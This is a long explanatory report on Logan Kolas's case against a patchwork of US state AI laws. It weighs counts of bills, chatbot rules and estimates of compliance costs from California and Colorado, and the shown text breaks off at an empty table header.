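# Logan Kolas on compliance costs and the patchwork of state AI laws

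## Who is Logan Kolas, and what is his case against state-by-state AI regulation?

Logan Kolas is an American policy analyst and the director of technology policy at the American Consumer Institute (ACI), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia. He argues that the United States is making a mistake by letting each state write its own rules for artificial intelligence. His objection is mostly economic. Complying with a patchwork of state laws on the same subject that differ in definitions, duties or enforcement costs money, and he thinks small firms bear that cost much less easily than large ones. He wants Congress to set a national framework and, until it does, wants states to rely mainly on laws they already have.

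Kolas was a research associate on trade policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, according to the biography in his *Key Principles for State Data Privacy Laws* (2023). His research there included the burden of regulation on businesses and families. He holds a bachelor's degree in economics and political science and a master's in applied economics. After Cato, he became an economic policy analyst at the Buckeye Institute in Columbus, Ohio, where he wrote about state taxes, the minimum wage, data privacy and eventually AI. By late 2024 he was signing letters for ACI.

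In *New Hampshire Digital Choice Act*, his written testimony to a New Hampshire committee, Kolas (2026) described ACI as "an independent research and educational institution" that promotes consumer welfare in a free market. He had introduced Buckeye to Ohio legislators in nearly the same words in *Policies in House Bill 376 Offer a Smarter Way*, adding that its mission was to advance free-market policy in the states. He does not name a funder in either description. ACI belongs to the free-market camp, though its name might suggest a consumer watchdog. The groups that sign letters alongside it include Americans for Tax Reform, Americans for Prosperity and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

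States are writing their own AI laws because Congress has not passed a comprehensive one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed federal moratorium that would have barred enforcement of state AI laws for several years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led the effort to kill it, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, ordinarily requires Congress to act. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act to create a nationwide framework. That month the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described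 the draft as the latest attempt at preemption and judged that any such law would require bipartisan compromise.

### The argument, step by step

Kolas has not set out his case as a formal chain, but his texts supply one.

1. States are considering a very large number of AI bills. In the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, an essay from early 2026, Kolas and his co-author count more than 1,500, though they worry more about bad ideas spreading than about the volume.

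2. The bills impose different duties. The same essay describes "several distinct patchworks" inside the general one. On chatbots alone, some states propose broad notification rules while others legislate for child users, AI companions or therapy, each with its own definitions.

3. Differing duties raise fixed costs, which do not grow in proportion to a firm's sales. The fullest account comes from Hederman and Kolas (2024), in *A Healthcare World Reimagined*, a Buckeye report. A firm first pays to learn what the rules allow, then buys software and hardware to do what they require, then hires engineers and lawyers to keep up as legislatures amend them.

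4. Small firms struggle to carry those costs, so fewer of them start or survive. Hederman and Kolas contrast Google's AI research budget with the average start-up's operating budget of about $655,000, a figure they take from Engine, a start-up advocacy group.

5. Incumbents, the large firms already established in a market, come out stronger. Hederman and Kolas call this a "regulatory moat" and allow that lawmakers may not mean to dig it.

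6. Innovation slows and consumers lose. In the healthcare report the losses are concrete: Hederman and Kolas credit AI early warnings of sepsis with raising survival rates, and they expect regulation to delay or cancel many benefits of that kind.

The argument about fixed costs is the best-developed part of the case, and Hederman and Kolas made it about state privacy laws. They apply it to AI because privacy laws govern the data that developers use to train their systems. That connection is fair, but a law on data deletion and a law on chatbot notices may cost very different amounts to follow. The claim that higher costs lead to fewer start-ups has even weaker support, since comparing budgets shows which companies would feel a cost, not how many founders gave up. Hederman and Kolas also describe another way large incumbents can gain power, which is by helping to write the rules. Their example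 is "assurance laboratories" for medical AI, run by universities with big technology companies. The Food and Drug Administration, a federal agency, encouraged those partnerships, so a single national rulebook would not obviously prevent the problem.

A deeper problem is that Kolas combines two complaints, that state laws differ and that they are too strict. If all fifty states adopted Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment or impact that results from an automated system), the patchwork on that subject would end, but he would presumably oppose every copy. "Contagion" also conflicts with "patchwork", since states that copy one another converge. His earlier work on privacy answered this objection by arguing that near-copies still cost money. Montana borrowed a familiar model but applied it to businesses handling the data of 50,000 consumers, where other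 states used 100,000, so lawyers had another set of rules to check. How much such small differences cost is an empirical question, and the answer could vary widely from law to law.

### The premise that existing law is enough

Cost alone cannot settle whether a law is worth having, so Kolas's case also depends on the premise that existing law already covers most of what the new bills are for. In *AI Policy Contagion*, he and his co-author cite surveys by the Democratic attorneys general of Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey, who list consumer protection, deceptive-practice and civil rights laws they can already enforce against AI systems. These officials are good sources for the argument because they have no evident interest in playing down the need for regulation. The essay also cites matching federal laws and the courts. In 2024, Hederman and Kolas had made the narrower point that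 the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and some state privacy laws already apply to AI evaluations in credit, jobs, insurance and housing.

The surveys show that existing law applies to AI, but not that people harmed by an AI system can use that law. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that software played a part in the decision, and some of the new state requirements, such as impact assessments, are meant to reveal such uses. A state law written for one technology can also give people a remedy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* cites Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy act, which requires companies to get explicit consent before collecting biometric data. Plaintiffs used the act to win a $650 million settlement over Facebook's face-recognition tagging.

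Kolas's side is not entirely consistent about the courts, either. *AI Policy Contagion* lists America's "very active trial bar" among the existing safeguards, "for better or worse". But the ACI report that he and his co-author promote in that essay criticizes Florida's proposed AI law for private lawsuits that would feed "an over-eager plaintiff's bar". Bendily quotes that passage with approval in *Louisiana's AI bills should avoid the pitfalls of the 'Terrible Ten'*. One can hold both views, but then the quality of the lawsuits matters, and the claim that existing remedies suffice needs more argument than it gets.

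### The texts, from 2024 to 2026

The earliest of his main ACI texts is a late 2024 letter against the draft Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which he signed with 23 others. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* reproduces it. The signatories argued that compliance costs would hurt small businesses, favour "Big Tech" and make Texas unwelcoming to open-source projects, but they did not estimate those costs. They recommended Utah's "light-touch" framework instead and urged Texas to make current laws work for AI before adding new ones. They also called the bill a "restrictive, blue-state model", though ACI's later list of the worst offenders includes two red states, Florida and Arkansas.

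Kolas summed up his wider complaint in a blog post as "big-government federalism". He granted that AI companies enjoy many advantages in the United States but wrote that this kind of federalism "erodes these advantages at every turn", a line that the Center for the Study of Federalism's *"Big-Government Federalism" and Artificial Intelligence* quoted. Federalism usually appeals to American conservatives because it limits the federal government, but Kolas argues that states can over-govern too.

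*The AI Terrible Ten*, which the American Consumer Institute published with R Street around the start of 2026, makes this complaint by ranking state policies from 2025.

| Rank | Category | Law or bill named | Signed by a governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AI fairness" and anti-bias laws | Colorado's Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence Act | Yes |
| 2 | Precautionary frameworks | Hawaii's AI Safety and Regulation Act | No |
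| 3 | Algorithmic pricing rules | New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act; California's Cartwright Act amendments | Yes, both |
| 4 | Automation taxes | New York's Robot Tax Act | No |
| 5 | Omnibus packages | Florida's AI Bill of Rights | No |
| 6 | Bans on AI mental healthcare | Nevada's AB 406 | Yes |
| 7 | Frontier model safety | New York's RAISE Act | Yes |
| 8 | Content provenance and transparency | California's AI Transparency Act amendments | Yes |
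| 9 | Ownership of models and outputs | Arkansas's act on model training and generated content | Yes |
| 10 | Tougher criminal penalties | Michigan's amendments to a 1931 act | No |

Governors had signed laws in six of the ten categories. The other four contained only proposals, and Hederman and Kolas had already criticized two of them, the Hawaii bill and the New York robot tax, in April 2024. Most entries are on the list because of their content. Kolas objects to Nevada's ban because it closes a market during a shortage of mental health workers, which it would do regardless of Ohio's law. The list is therefore better evidence of which rules ACI dislikes than of how much the differences between them cost.

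*AI Policy Contagion* followed soon after and added an account of how these ideas spread between states. Florida's package inspired a Louisiana proposal. New York followed California in regulating frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. California's labelling rules for AI-generated content had imitators in three states before its governor asked the legislature to fix them. Kolas and his co-author call this "buyer's remorse", and it is among their stronger evidence because the doubts come from politicians who signed the laws. They also describe side effects that drafters may not have considered. Bills in Washington, Oregon and Pennsylvania, written with chatbots in mind, would require AI notices that could interrupt people who use AI for help with hearing or cognition.

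The neatest summary of Kolas's case comes from the economist Vance Ginn, who interviewed him for his podcast in April 2026. In his written takeaways, *AI Regulation Is Going Off the Rails with Logan Kolas*, Ginn (2026) lists, in his own words, three effects of the patchwork: higher compliance costs, discouraged start-ups and an advantage for large incumbents.

Ginn and the chief executive of Louisiana's Pelican Institute, where Bendily is a senior vice president, had both signed the Texas letter with Kolas. The ACI report presents four model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for states to adopt, as good examples, and ALEC cites the report when it promotes its own toolkit. None of this is improper, and groups on the other side also work in coalitions. But a fairly small circle of people is repeating the argument across these outlets, so the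 repetition should not count as independent confirmation.

### What he would do instead

*The AI Terrible Ten* calls a national framework the ideal solution, and in *AI Policy Contagion* Kolas and his co-author say Congress must decide how to divide authority between the federal government and the states. They do not say what duties, if any, the federal law should contain. This is a large omission, because a strict national law would end the patchwork just as well as a lenient one.

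States can adopt most of the other remedies alone. Ginn's summary includes technology-neutral rules, which target a harm whatever tool causes it, and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Kolas has pushed sandboxes since his time at Buckeye, but he and Hederman acknowledge that nearly all state sandbox commissions can pause only administrative rules, not laws passed by the legislature, and that many of the restrictions that slow AI are federal. Lawfare reports that Utah's AI office already offers companies "regulatory mitigation", and ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* contains a model bill for a similar office with power to grant temporary relief.

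"Right to compute" laws go furthest. Montana has passed one, and *AI Policy Contagion* lists New Hampshire, Ohio, South Dakota and South Carolina as considering others. Kolas and his co-author say a state could still regulate computation, but the law would have to be "narrowly tailored" and serve a "compelling government interest", the words American courts use for their most demanding test of a law. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) describes the burden on government more mildly, as proof of a "legitimate interest", which almost any consumer protection law could meet. The wording a state enacts therefore greatly affects how much it can regulate. A right to compute is also in tension with technology-neutral rules, because it gives one technology special protection.

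Neither sandboxes nor compute rights make state laws more alike. They make the law lighter in the states that adopt them, which is a different goal. Kolas once had a plan for making state laws alike, and he published it at Buckeye. He is the sole named author of The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023), a brief on data privacy. A federal law that preempted the states would be "optimal", he wrote, but only if it was clear, concise and gave little power to unelected agencies. Failing that, states should harmonise in three ways:

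- give firms a legal defence if they follow the privacy standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that updates them regularly;
- join voluntary compacts whose members enforce identical statutes, so that some states might follow an Ohio-Tennessee model and others a Californian one;
- or, without a compact, copy a dominant law closely, as states did with the Uniform Commercial Code.

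Two months later, he wrote more bluntly in The Hill that Congress "cannot be trusted" to pass responsible privacy rules (*On data privacy, look to the states and not to Europe*).

This is partly consistent with his position on AI. In both fields he prefers a narrow federal law that displaces state laws, and his low opinion of Congress in 2023 was a prediction about its performance, not a view on who should govern. His fallback did change, from asking states to pass the same privacy law to mostly asking them not to pass AI laws. A charitable explanation is timing. A dozen states already had comprehensive privacy laws by August 2023, so it was too late to ask for restraint, whereas most states had yet to pass a broad AI law. But Hederman and Kolas were still proposing compacts for "AI-related statutes" in April 2024, and *AI Policy Contagion* does not mention them. That omission is unfortunate,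 because a compact would address the differences between state laws directly and would not have to wait for Washington. His most consistent preference seems to be for light regulation, with the level of government a secondary matter. In July 2023, for example, he argued in pieces listed by The Buckeye Institute that states should have a say in immigration visas because central planners had failed.

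### The gap that preemption could leave

Opponents of preemption ask what would protect people until Congress acts. In *AI needs rules -- and states cannot be forced to wait*, published in April 2026, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argues that blocking the states while Congress does nothing means nobody acts. He points out that states often moved first on consumer protection, car safety and labour law. Critics of the moratorium in the 2025 debate likewise feared losing some of the only protections in place.

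Kolas's side replies that removing AI-specific rules would not leave AI unregulated if fraud, discrimination and consumer statutes stay in force. It also replies that the goal is a federal framework, not a ban with nothing in its place. R Street's Adam Thierer, who also signed the Texas letter, asked Congress to act "promptly" on a framework in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (Thierer 2025). *AI Policy Contagion* calls for a framework and does not mention a moratorium.

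These replies work reasonably well for a biased loan decision or a fraudulent advertisement, but badly for frontier models. Kolas and his co-author do not name an existing law that adequately addresses catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. They say these risks are best left to federal policymakers, who have better information and security clearances. They may well be right about who should regulate, but Congress has not done so, and removing the New York and California laws before it acts would leave the gap that Branch describes.

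The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, written by conservatives who doubt that the patchwork is as dire as the administration claims, favours a compromise, a bill by Senator Blackburn whose preemption clause would let states enact stronger protections for children and consumers. This federal floor would guarantee some protection everywhere, but it would also preserve much of the variation in state laws above the floor, and therefore much of the cost that Kolas wants to remove.

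## How many state AI bills are there, and how many become rules that firms must follow?

State legislators introduced nearly twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024. About 12% of the 2025 bills became law, and about a fifth of those laws put duties on private firms that build or use AI. The headline totals count all introduced bills, so they are a poor measure of what firms must do.

MultiState, which tracks legislation for hundreds of clients, has some of the highest totals. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 1,208 bills for 2025 and 634 for 2024. Staff at the Kentucky Legislature (2024) found 479 for 2024. For 2025, Winters and Weiland's *Debunking The Deregulators* cites a total of 1,065 from a Vanderbilt University database. They wrote it for the Consumer Federation of America to dispute the claim that state AI laws form an impossible patchwork.

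Other trackers count only bills that could affect business. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of 589 such bills. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked 210 for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum.

| Year | Source | Date of count | Bills | Laws | What counts |
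|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kentucky Legislature | October 2024 | 479 | – | Bills "related to AI" |
| 2024 | MultiState | Full year | 634 | 99 | Anything on AI, including task forces, budgets and driverless cars |
| 2025 | MultiState | Full year | 1,208 | 144 | The same |
| 2025 | Winters and Weiland | August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 | All AI bills active in Vanderbilt's database |
| 2025 | IAPP | Full year | 589 | – | Private-sector AI bills |
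| 2025 | Gluck and colleagues | October 2025 | 210 | about 9% | Bills that could affect private developers and deployers |
| 2026 | R Street Institute (Kolas and co-author) | March 2026 | more than 1,500 | – | Bills with "an artificial intelligence (AI) nexus" |

The counts differ mostly because trackers define an AI bill differently. MultiState includes "right to compute" and sandbox bills, so its total counts proposals that Kolas supports alongside proposals such as a robot tax. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tried to remove bills that mention AI only in passing, such as an Arizona pornography bill with a single reference to facial recognition. Of the 1,804 state and federal bills that remained, about 30% focused on setting up task forces. Winters and Weiland cite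 a narrower IAPP tracker, which covers only rules that apply to private firms generally. In July 2025 it held 56 bills, six of which had passed.

A bill from 2025 can appear in the totals for both 2025 and 2026. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports that 44 states entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and that 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over. Kolas and his co-author write that more than 1,500 bills "sit" in the states, which seems to mean pending bills, so the difference between that figure and 1,208 shouldn't be read as growth. That same month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that states had introduced 1,200 bills in 2026, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Later in the session, Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* again put the total above 1,500, across 45 states.

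### What happened to the 2025 bills

The Institute for Family Studies memo contains two 12% figures that are easy to confuse. The first is the share of 2025 bills that became law, 136 of 1,136, or 12.0%. These numbers come from MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a November report that misprints the share as 10%. The second is the memo's own finding that 33 of the 276 AI-related laws states enacted from 2023 to 2025, also 12.0%, contained rules specific to developers, deployers or both. The 33 include laws on firms that merely use AI, so it is wrong to say that 12% of state AI laws target developers.

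The Institute drew its set of 276 from public lists kept by MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures, with a few additions from the Future of Privacy Forum. It left out driverless cars and let one law count in several categories. Its figure of 33 looks low, because it finds laws with private-sector duties in only 12 states over three years, while MultiState's November list has 26 such laws in 13 states from 2025 alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 laws in 14 states for the same three years as the Institute. These trackers evidently use different criteria, but all count dozens of laws, not hundreds.

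MultiState's full-year figures sort the 144 laws of 2025 by whom they bind.

| Whom the law binds | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse AI, mainly to make deepfakes | 67 | 46.5% |
| Private developers or deployers | 28 | 19.4% |
| Nobody (task forces, permission for tests and so on) | 27 | 18.8% |
| Government bodies only | 22 | 15.3% |

By this count, 2.3% of the bills introduced in 2025 became laws that impose duties on private developers or deployers. The November list of 26 laws has ten under developers and sixteen under deployers, though several of the developer laws bind both. Fifteen of the sixteen deployer laws cover a single trade or use, most often healthcare.

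Some of these duties are tiny. Oregon bars nonhumans from using certain nursing titles, and one Utah law on the list mainly delays the expiration of an older one. But California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework. The sorting also misses some burdens. MultiState files a Texas law under deepfakes, although the law gives AI apps and websites 72 hours to take down sexual deepfakes after a reasonable request. Gluck and colleagues point out that rules on government use can affect companies that sell to government. The figure of 28 could be somewhat too high or too low, but nothing in the lists suggests it is off by a factor of ten.

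Counts of introduced bills also mislead about which states make the rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later* compares two large states on the five most common bill topics. New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. Winters and Weiland add that 62% of the 2025 laws in their data came from states that Trump won, which they cite to counter Adam Thierer's warning that California and New York would set national policy. But Thierer's warning holds up better when the count leaves out laws on deepfake crimes and study groups. California passed eight of the 26 laws on MultiState's November list, and Texas, in second place, passed four.

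State AI lawmaking slowed only a little in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports New York University's count of 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. California had not yet finished its legislative work. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* show that its legislature considered 96 AI bills and sent fewer than half to the governor by September.

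### Several patchworks, or a consensus

The number of state AI laws is a weak measure of a patchwork, because a firm can comply with ten identical laws in one way but may have to make two products if two laws conflict. Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, describes three possible outcomes in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges*. States may converge on one standard, settle on a few frameworks, or produce rules too different to group. In the second case, the strictest framework usually becomes the national norm, as he thinks happened with data privacy. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, likewise blames inconsistency more than any single rule.

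Kolas and his co-author say there are really several AI patchworks, and chatbots are their best example. Utah lets a start-up offer a mental health chatbot if the bot discloses that it is not human, labels its advertisements and does not sell users' health data. Illinois requires a licensed professional to provide any therapy. Nevada bars AI from practising mental healthcare, and Maine went from a simple disclosure rule in 2025 to a ban on therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Engine. No notice or setting makes the same chatbot legal in all four states, so the firm would have to change the service or block some users.

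Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, are a milder case. California requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, a reminder every three hours for minors, and a protocol for responding to suicidal users. New York also requires a notice and a protocol for self-harm. States enacted 14 laws on companion or similar chatbots in the first half of 2026, and Babwah Brennen finds that most build on those two. A company that already complies in California could probably reuse much of that work. Some differences remain, particularly over age checks, where Republican bills tend to be stricter. California will also require annual reports to its suicide prevention office from July 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States*.

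Algorithmic pricing is their other main example. Kolas and his co-author count more than 50 proposals in 2025, and in May 2026 a lawyer on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026) named it as the most common subject of that year's bills. New York requires disclosure, California restricts pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data, and in April 2026 Maryland became the first state to prohibit certain differential pricing. A national retailer has to learn all of these rules, but they do not contradict one another, and a single federal statute could include them all. In *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing*, Kolas and a co-author accept that disclosure laws are "less problematic than direct price controls" but worry about confusion if several jurisdictions add their own.

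MultiState's *What Is AI?* reports that states also have no common legal definition of AI. Some definitions cover any system that simulates human intelligence, others cover only software with specific decision-making functions, and some lawmakers avoid the term and write "automated system". Bills modelled on Colorado's 2024 act differed from it in their details. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, found that Colorado exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees, while bills in Hawaii and Illinois set the threshold at 25. A New York bill required an independent audit every 18 months.

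No state enacted a law like Colorado's in 2025, though, and Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such broad protections in 2026, when Colorado cut back its own act. Gluck and colleagues still find the influence of the act's terms "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" in Utah and Montana statutes. Shared terms could help firms if they mean the same thing everywhere, but the Institute for Family Studies notes that bills define "high risk" differently, and a small firm could easily miss the difference.

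The Institute nonetheless sees a consensus. Sacks had complained of "fifty states going in fifty different directions", and the Institute replies in its memo that state laws share the same concerns, including transparency, safety and human control over important decisions. This is a fairly persuasive answer to Sacks. Thirty-eight states have passed laws on deepfakes since 2023, for example, and red and blue states now regulate chatbots. It is a much weaker answer to Kolas, because laws that share a concern can still impose different duties on firms. Lawmakers in Utah and Illinois both worry about AI therapy, but Utah requires disclosure and Illinois requires a licensed therapist. The Institute concedes that the laws do not all share "the same definitions and language", which is a large part of what Kolas means by a patchwork.

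### The cost of bills that have not passed

Defenders of Kolas can reply that a bill costs firms money before it passes, because they have to track it without knowing its final form or whether other states will copy it.

Monitoring bills is a real expense, and clients pay MultiState to do it. Winters and Weiland play this down by noting that states consider nearly 250,000 bills a year, of which AI accounts for about 0.4%. That comparison is not very helpful, since a chatbot company does not have to read most of them. The nearly 100 chatbot bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* are a better measure of its task. But the Forum updates the tracker every week and follows the bills that are advancing, so a founder has a manageable amount to read.

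The cost of uncertainty is harder to judge. MultiState says that fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject become law, and legislators often weaken bills before they pass. Texas removed many of the private-sector duties from the act that Kolas and his co-signatories had opposed in draft, and a broad Connecticut bill shrank to little more than transparency rules and then failed. A firm that prepared early for either would have wasted money, so most would sensibly wait. Waiting is riskier once a law has passed but keeps changing, as in Colorado, where legislators postponed the 2024 act and then rewrote it. Colorado supports Kolas's point about uncertainty, though the uncertainty there came from an enacted law and not the mass of pending bills.

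Pham and colleagues tested directly whether state bills copy model bills. They split their 1,804 bills into sentences and compared them with three model bills: one reportedly promoted by the software company Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from ALEC, whose models Kolas recommends. They called a bill "highly similar" if at least ten sentences of a model closely matched its text. Only 12 bills met that test for the Lawyers' Committee model, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's, which is at most 1.4% of the sample. The ACLU has a stake in the findings because it endorsed a federal bill that closely follows the Lawyers' Committee text, but the method is open and the matches include ideas from both sides.

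These results are compatible with Kolas's account of contagion, because the study did not look for copies of enacted laws such as California's, and a state can borrow an idea without copying the wording. The 14 chatbot laws are good evidence that states borrow from each other, usually with changes. Illinois legislators, for instance, followed California and New York on frontier models in 2026 but added a yearly outside audit. A developer that already complied in the first two states could probably reuse most of its safety paperwork in Illinois but would also have to pay an auditor.

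## What does compliance cost a startup or small firm?

The dollar figures in Kolas's work concern privacy law and come from other people. In the executive summary of *The AI Terrible Ten*, the American Consumer Institute complains of "mountains of paperwork" but does not estimate their cost. The start-up budget in his healthcare report with Hederman shows how little a small firm can afford but not what any law would cost it.

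Kolas's 2023 privacy brief for The Buckeye Institute cites three estimates of the cost of state privacy laws. California's attorney general put the cost of that state's law at $55 billion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, put it at $46 billion for Californians and $32 billion for everyone else. ITIF also estimated that privacy laws in all fifty states would impose $98 billion to $112 billion a year in out-of-state costs. Business groups and opinion writers who make a similar argument about AI instead cite a 17% overhead from an EU-funded study, a cost of $16,000 a year per small firm that apparently comes from a California state agency, and an estimate of 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado from a think tank there.

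### Privacy law as a stand-in for AI law

ITIF (2022) used an economic model to estimate the cost if Congress passed no privacy law and every state passed its own. Businesses and consumers would pay $98 billion to $112 billion, counting only what each state's law would cost those outside that state. Small firms would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of that, or about a fifth.

The $239 billion that others cite comes from the same work, ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), where the national row of the table totals $239.3 billion a year. Of this, $112.2 billion matches the top of the out-of-state range, and the remaining $127.1 billion is evidently what the laws would cost their own states' economies. The total is therefore the cost of regulating privacy in every state. Kolas used the smaller, out-of-state figure, which suits his argument better because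 it is closer to the cost of a patchwork.

Even the smaller figure probably overstates duplication. A Texas firm that follows only California's privacy law bears an out-of-state cost but has just one set of rules to learn. ITIF also assumed fifty state laws. Crenshaw (2026), who runs technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce and wants a federal privacy law, counted 20, most of them modeled on Virginia's. The Buckeye brief confusingly compares the attorney general's $55 billion initial cost with ITIF's $46 billion annual cost.

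State AI laws, like state privacy laws, can bind firms in other states. An Ohio chatbot company, for example, has to follow California's rules if it wants Californian customers. But the dollar amounts for privacy laws don't carry over to AI, because comprehensive privacy laws apply to large businesses of almost every kind, while most of the state AI laws that bind private firms cover a single trade or use.

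### California's price per firm

The most detailed official estimate covers the California Privacy Protection Agency's 2024 draft rules. The draft required businesses that used automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, to notify people, let them opt out and explain how the system worked. It also required risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the agency, estimated the cost of compliance by multiplying hours of work by hourly wages. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute later asked three chatbots to estimate the same hours.

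| Duty | Official hours, first year | Official cost per firm | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 120 | $6,768 | 400–580 hours | 90–250 hours |
| Automated-decision rules | 240–360 | $21,874–$32,810 | 450–730 hours | 80–300 hours |

The official hours are rough estimates. Behnke and colleagues got the 120 hours from talking to industry, but they used their own judgement for automated decisions, assuming a firm would need four to six hours a day for 60 working days. They counted only the work that the draft added to existing law, and expected later years to cost 15% to 30% of the first.

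Together the two duties cost roughly $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year, or 4% to 6% of the $655,000 start-up budget that Hederman and Kolas cite. That expense would hurt a small firm, but the rules apply only to businesses with revenue above about $28 million, those that buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling such data. Most firms with a $655,000 budget would be exempt, though a popular consumer app might not be.

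Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, argued that the official estimate was too low. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, requested their review. They pointed out that Behnke and colleagues left out companies in other states that sell to Californians, and including them could add several billion dollars in the first year. The wage rates also omitted benefits such as health insurance and pensions, and a 30% correction would add more than $1 billion. Their most persuasive objection is that when someone opts out, the firm needs people to make the decision by hand. They conceded that such effects are hard to quantify.

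Rinehart reached a similar view in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He argued that small firms often hire outsiders, and that at a consultant's market rate of $148 an hour the risk assessment would cost $17,760. That is a useful correction, but his use of chatbots to estimate hours is much weaker. The models' answers for one task range from 90 to 580 hours, and Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic".

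His ten-year totals also seem about ten times too high. Using the official inputs, he estimates that the automated-decision rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion. But $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine add up to only about $2 billion to $3 billion. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025), Rinehart used four language models to estimate that another California bill, AB 1018, would cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. That estimate deserves little weight without evidence from real firms.

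The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed its rules. It stopped counting a tool as automated decision-making if a human takes part in the decision, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The changes cut the official estimate of the whole package's ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). So even if the critics were right about the draft, its per-firm figures are probably too high for the final rules in some respects.

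The California Privacy Protection Agency's final estimate, in its August 2025 *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, is that a small business would pay $6,058 to $38,225 at the start and $16,377 a year for ten years. These amounts cover everything in the package, and cybersecurity audits accounted for more than half of the first-year cost in the draft. The listed amounts presumably describe a firm that has to do everything, including the audits, rather than an average firm. The $4.8 billion total over ten years works out to about $9,200 a year for each of the 52,326 covered businesses, less than half the $20,431 that the agency lists for a "typical" business.

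Others often leave out these qualifications when they repeat the number. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber, say the rules will cost California's small businesses "nearly $16,000" a year and imagine a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI. The agency puts the number of small businesses covered by the rules at only 6,915 to 27,659, and very few of those can be coffee shops. Two months later, Crenshaw gave the annual cost as more than $10,000.

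The 17% figure has also been repeated outside its original context. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance makes up 17.22% of the total cost of building an AI system subject to regulation. Fortune's opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) attributes what looks like the same figure to "industry estimates" and applies it to AI system expenses generally. The figure comes from Europe and covers only regulated systems, so it is weak evidence of the costs for a company whose product no state regulates. The App Association is more careful in S&P Global Market Intelligence, which quotes its representative as saying that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

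### Colorado's forecasts

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered systems that make or influence "consequential" decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, assess each system's impact every year, tell people when a system was being used, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal to a human. Developers had to document their training data, the system's limits and their tests for discrimination. The Act exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from some of these duties. It gave individuals no right to sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so only the state could enforce it. The maximum civil penalty was $20,000 per violation (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

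Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations. He warned in his signing statement that a complicated state compliance regime could hold back innovation and competition, and he asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect.

The best-known forecast comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), published by the Common Sense Institute, a research group that calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise". It runs REMI's commercial model of Colorado's economy under several assumptions, and the results for 2030 vary enormously with the assumption.

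| What the model assumes | Jobs lost | GDP lost | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
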